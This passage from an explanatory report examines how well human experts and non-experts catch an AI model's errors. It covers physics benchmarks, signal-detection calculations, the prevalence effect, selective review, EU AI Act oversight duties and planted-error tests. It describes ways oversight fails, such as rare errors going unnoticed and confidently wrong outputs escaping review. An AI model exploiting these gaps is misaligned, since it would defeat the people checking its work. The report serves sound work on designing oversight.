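The expert can treat almost any disagreement with the weakest model as an error in the output, but would be wrong to do so with the strongest model more than two thirds of the time. The strongest model makes fewer physics mistakes than the expert, so most of their disagreements are due to the expert's mistakes.

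The expert can still help. The 69 disagreements include all 20 of the model's errors, so an expert who rechecked those problems could find every one. But the expert would first have to spend 1,000 days solving all the problems, which is far too long to find 20 errors. In reality, the expert's and the model's mistakes would also be related. If both made the same mistake, they would agree, and nobody would recheck that problem.

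Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker models' errors would still have been obvious to an expert. For example, two models solving a four-dimensional problem used formulas that are valid only in five dimensions.

### What can people still check?

A person doesn't need to redo a model's calculation to check whether it answered the question. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem whose answer was the sum of three numbers. On all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192. But each time it answered with the sum of their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128. Someone who couldn't have derived the three numbers could still catch this error by rereading the question.

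Other checks take more expertise but still much less work than solving the problem. In another example, the model agreed that a material was a superconductor but overlooked a special case that the question allowed, in which electrons can't move between sites. A physicist who habitually tests extreme cases might catch this quickly. The model also sometimes applied a correct published result to a problem that didn't meet the result's conditions, which an expert could catch by checking them.

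Asking the model again may not reveal an error. In both of these examples, it made the same mistake on all four attempts, so a reviewer who treated agreement between attempts as confirmation would have become more confident in a wrong answer. A different model or method gives a more independent check.

When an expert and a strong model disagree, it makes sense to compare the two solutions and find the step where they differ. The physicists who supplied the *TheoPhysEval* problems could recognise their own errors once they had a reason to look for them. Checking only the disagreements requires some humility, but it is much faster than checking every answer from scratch.

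A numerical test can also settle some disagreements. But *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of theoretical physics problems, points out that a correct number doesn't prove the argument behind it is valid. That matters when someone wants to use the same argument on another problem.

In mathematics, software can sometimes check the argument. Chandra and colleagues cite an AI solution to a long-standing question about percolation, the way connected paths form in a random network. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A mathematician still has to check that the statement the computer verified is the one people wanted proved, but doesn't have to look for errors in the proof.

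## What do these studies show about human oversight of automated systems?

Human oversight works only if people notice a system's errors and can do something about them. Domain expertise helps people notice errors a great deal, but it does much less to keep them attentive or make them willing and able to overrule the system. Most experiments also make oversight look easier than it is, because participants see far more errors than a working system would make.

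### What does an overseer need besides expertise?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person's oversight is effective only if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | How a radiologist might fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | The software offers no way to reject a finding |
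| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to recognise a risk and deal with it | The radiologist can't tell a harmless loop in a blood vessel from an aneurysm |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | The radiologist is too tired to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | The radiologist mainly wants to clear the queue |

Sterz and colleagues say that domain expertise improves epistemic access and sometimes causal power, two of their four conditions for effective oversight. A pilot who can land a plane by hand has an option that a passenger lacks. They don't list expertise as a source of the other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions. Training could help with all four, for example by teaching people to notice when their attention is slipping. These links are based mostly on argument, and Sterz and colleagues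 say that some of them need considerable empirical research.

Signal detection theory covers only part of human oversight. Sensitivity, or d′, mainly measures epistemic access. The criterion, which is how readily people judge an output to be wrong, partly reflects what they want and how burdensome it is to object. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may let stand some outputs they recognise as bad.

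Neither measure covers what happens after someone objects. Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection also depends on whether the available interventions work. A simple formula combines the two:

errors prevented = wrong outputs × hit rate × share of hits that lead to a correction

If a model makes 40 errors, an expert who catches 77% of them but gets only half of those corrected prevents about 15. A novice who catches 43% and gets all of those corrected prevents about 17. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

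### What happens when only 4% of outputs are wrong?

In Ford and Keane's study of ordinary and Kannada numerals, 43% of the labels were wrong. Few organisations would use such an inaccurate model. Suppose instead that a model mislabels 40 of 1,000 images (4%), and that people check the labels as well as Ford and Keane's participants did. The figures below are calculated from the study's published rates and do not appear in the study.

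| | Fluent readers | Non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged (of 40) | 31 | 17 |
| Right labels flagged (of 960) | 3 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 15% |

In the experiment itself, about three quarters of people's objections to Kannada labels were right. The share falls to 15% here even though their skill is the same, because there are now 24 right labels for every wrong one, and so many more chances to object by mistake. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

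share of flags that are right = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

For non-readers, hp is 0.43 × 0.04, or about 0.017, and f(1 − p) is 0.099 × 0.96, or about 0.095. Dividing 0.017 by the sum of the two gives 15%.

If every objection overturned the label, fluent readers would cut the number of errors from 40 to about a dozen. Non-readers would raise it to 118, because they would miss 23 of the 40 errors and overturn 95 correct labels. Their objections could still be useful if sent to an expert, who would have 112 images to check instead of 1,000 but would never see the 23 errors the non-readers missed.

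Non-readers could try to do better by changing how readily they object. Under the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is:

c = ln[(right outputs / wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best criterion at a 4% error rate is 0.92 for fluent readers, close to the 0.98 estimated from the experiment. For non-readers it is 2.86, at which they would object to almost nothing. They would probably catch none of the 40 errors, so the organisation would probably gain nothing by asking them.

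If missing an error is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, both groups should flag labels far more often. Each group would then catch about 39 of the 40 errors, but fluent readers would wrongly flag about 92 correct labels and non-readers about 737. People without expertise can therefore catch nearly every error, but only by sending most of the labels to someone else to check.

Expertise also makes it easier to notice that a model is getting worse. Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for monitoring many outputs for problems. If the error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, fluent readers' flags would rise from 34 to about 65 per 1,000 labels. Non-readers' flags would rise only from 112 to about 126, and the count could easily vary by 10 between batches by chance.

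### Rare errors may be easier to miss

These calculations assume that people check as carefully when 4% of the labels are wrong as when 43% are. They may not, because people tend to miss things they rarely find, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested whether this happens with a model's errors. Online workers looked at 120 images of ten letters each and decided whether each image contained a perfect T. The other letters looked like Ls with off-centre crossbars. A simulated model drew a blue box around any letter it identified as a T, and the researchers told the workers that the model could be wrong.

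In one experiment, 208 people each worked with a model that was right between 50% and 95% of the time. Some of the model's errors were false alarms, in which it boxed an L in an image that contained no T. These should have been easy to spot, because a person only had to look inside the box. People with the least accurate model rejected nearly all of the false alarms, but people with the most accurate model rejected significantly fewer.

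People did much worse when the model failed to mark a T. On average, they found less than 70% of these Ts, whatever the model's accuracy. In a separate experiment, people without a model found about 74% of all Ts.

The evidence that rarity caused the lapses is fairly weak. With the most accurate model, each person saw only two false alarms of this kind. Three later experiments varied the model's accuracy between 70% and 90% and got mixed results. In some conditions, people caught more false alarms when the model was more accurate. In the experiments by Ford and colleagues, fluent digit readers showed no sign of overlooking rare errors, but they judged far fewer items than someone who checks a reliable system all day.

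Even if the prevalence effect is real, a more accurate model is still better. In the first experiment with the simulated model, people's overall accuracy rose from 87% with the worst model to 97% with the best, because they had fewer errors to catch.

Almost anyone can tell a T from an L up close, so the participants knew enough to reject the false alarms. In a later experiment, people who accepted the false alarms answered faster than people who rejected them, which suggests that they hadn't checked and so their knowledge couldn't help them. The experiments don't show how much the rarity of errors affects professionals, who have more at stake but may spend years watching a system that is nearly always right.

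### Would it help to check fewer outputs?

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops where experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to look for errors in 82 student answers graded by an AI, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades, on the AI's known weaknesses, or on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Choosing enjoyable answers might keep people motivated, but it would leave errors in the difficult ones. The workshops studied how people experienced the work and did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

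Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could choose which outputs a person reviews. In a hypothetical example, the software picks out 100 of the 1,000 labels, including 30 of the 40 wrong ones. At the rates in Ford and Keane's study, fluent readers would catch about 23 errors instead of 31, but would check only a tenth as many labels. About 65% of non-readers' flags would be correct, compared with 15% when they check everything. Errors would also make up a larger share of what people review, which might help them stay alert.

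However, nobody would look at the other ten errors. If the software chose outputs for review by the model's confidence, it would leave out the cases in which the model was confidently wrong. An organisation would have to check a random sample of the remaining outputs to estimate how many errors it was missing.

### People help most when they make different mistakes from the model

A person's overall accuracy doesn't determine how many of a model's errors they can catch. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 images with 90% accuracy, and the model misreads 40 of them. The first reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's, so this reviewer misreads only about four of those 40 images and can catch the model's errors on the other 36 or so. The second reviewer struggles with the same images as the model and misreads 30 of the 40, so this reviewer can catch only 10 errors.

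In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how closely people's and models' judgements agree. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or oven, and gave the same photographs to five image classifiers. They then estimated the correlation between judgements within different pairs, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

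| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A person and a model | about 0.4 |
| Two people | about 0.7 |
| Two models | 0.65 to 0.75 |

People and models tended to struggle with different photographs, so combining one person's answer with one model's could be more accurate than combining two people's answers. This sometimes held even when the model was less accurate than the person, but the two had to be about equally accurate, because the answers of a much less accurate partner add little useful information.

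In this study, people and models answered separately, and a statistical method combined their answers. Nobody reviewed a model's output, so the result shows how much an independent human opinion can add. People may lose some of that independence once they see the model's answer.

Overall skill may not be enough to make someone a good checker. In the tutoring study by Chen and colleagues, for example, people working alone struggled most with the items the AI got wrong. An organisation should measure how often people are right when its model is wrong, since those are the only cases in which they can catch an error.

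### What does EU law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires the providers that develop these systems to design them for effective oversight. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

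According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and provide the necessary support. Competence and training correspond roughly to epistemic access, and authority to causal power. Article 26 doesn't define competence or require a test of it. The professional association IAPP reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence of suitable oversight. Such a chart can't show whether the people it lists as having authority catch errors.

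As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
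| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2026 without ever meeting these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For some regulated products, the Commission can limit the oversight requirements if other EU law gives equivalent protection.

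A separate duty to support staff's "AI literacy" already applies, but under the amended Act organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. AI literacy is also different from domain expertise, since a recruiter could understand how a model works and still be a poor judge of engineers.

Making people aware of automation bias may improve their checking a little. Matzen and colleagues told some participants to look out for the model's errors and others simply to categorise every image correctly. The warned group rejected between 49% and 64% of the model's false alarms, depending on its accuracy, compared with between 33% and 55% in the other group. Even the warned participants accepted many errors that they could have spotted by looking inside a box.

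For some systems that identify people, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, as Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* notes. How much the second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In one test, Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. Two such officers would both accept about 2% of these photographs if their mistakes were unrelated, and 14% if they always made the same mistakes. The correlation of 0.7 between people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that the true figure would be well above 2%, although that study used photographs of objects and animals, not faces.

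### Testing overseers on known errors

An organisation could measure competence directly by adding outputs with known answers, both wrong and right, to people's normal work.

A useful test has to include many planted errors. If a person catches 31 of 40, the margin of error on their hit rate is about 13 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 270 errors. The planted errors should also resemble the model's real ones. Experts in the *EduPanel* study caught large errors far more often than small ones, so an employer could make the same staff look good or bad by choosing larger or smaller errors.

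Planted errors might also keep people alert. In another experiment by Matzen and colleagues, the model was right 90% of the time, but the mix of its errors varied. People rejected 89% of the easy false alarms when these made up two thirds of the errors, but only 50% when they made up one third. People also seemed to find more of the Ts that the model had missed when false alarms were more common (44% compared with 26%), but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test planted errors as a safeguard, and people might start looking only for errors that are easy to spot.

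The drawbacks of planting errors depend on the work. Adding 40 wrong labels to a batch of 1,000 takes little extra time, but in medical work an organisation must make sure that a planted error never reaches a patient's records. The planted labels would also roughly double the number of errors that people see, so they might check less carefully on days without a test.

Showing people a system's errors during training may also help. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people became better at recognising a system's failures after seeing it fail, but they also note that training has had inconsistent effects. In a study by He and colleagues, practice at debugging an AI's answers didn't improve people's later decisions. A test can at least show whether a training course worked.

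### Recording a judgement before showing the model's

Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers could make up their own minds before they see the system's output, because people can't be swayed by an answer they haven't seen. This should also preserve the independence that makes a human opinion valuable.

Having people answer before they see the system's suggestion doesn't guarantee that they will stick to a right answer. The birdwatchers studied by Morrison and colleagues and the quiz players studied by Gor and colleagues all answered first. Even expert birdwatchers often gave up right answers, while the quiz players, who could check a suggestion more easily, almost never did.

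An organisation can still benefit from the answer a person gives before seeing the model's if it records that answer. When the person then switches to the model's answer, a colleague could review the case without knowing which answer was the model's. The organisation can also use these records to measure how accurate people are without the model. Asking people how sure they are takes almost no extra effort. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, adding people's confidence ratings (low, medium or high) to one version of the method for combining human and model answers raised the combined accuracy on the most distorted photographs from 70.7% to 72.2%.

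The main drawback of asking people for independent judgements is the time it takes, because they have to do the whole task themselves. Reading a digit takes seconds, but reading every scan could remove most of the benefit of using AI, and the procedure would be impractical for a physics problem that takes a day. An organisation could save time by asking for independent judgements only on a random sample and on cases where a mistake would be especially harmful. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people accept a system less when they are made to think for themselves before deciding, so staff may also resist the procedure.

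### Choosing overseers by measured skill

People in the same job can perform very differently, as the Australian passport staff did, so an employer could gain a lot by choosing the best performers.

One of Matzen and colleagues' experiments used only workers with a "master" qualification, which the recruitment platform gives to people who consistently do good work. A later experiment was open to other workers and used some of the same sets of images.

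| Model's accuracy | False alarms rejected, master workers | False alarms rejected, later group | Missed Ts found, master workers | Missed Ts found, later group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 41% | 66% | 28% |
| 80% | 97% | 33% | 67% | 20% |
| 90% | 89% | 55% | 52% | 30% |

The researchers didn't assign people to these groups at random, and the later group saw an extra page of instructions, so selection may not explain the whole difference. But that page only reminded people to categorise all the images correctly, so it is unlikely to have made them so much worse.

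The gap probably reflects effort more than eyesight. Many people in the later group seem to have accepted almost every box, while others rejected nearly all the false ones. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 60% overall, but a person who always copied the 70%-accurate model would have scored 80% and stayed in the study, because copying also gave the right answer when the model boxed an L in an image that contained a T. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would also keep people who approve everything.

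Selection also has drawbacks. Matzen and colleagues stopped requiring the master qualification because they couldn't find enough people who had it. Test scores also depend partly on luck. If ten people who would each catch 70% of errors in the long run took a test with 40 errors, the top scorer would typically catch about 81%. That person would probably do worse on the job, so it makes sense to test top scorers again on new cases before relying on them.
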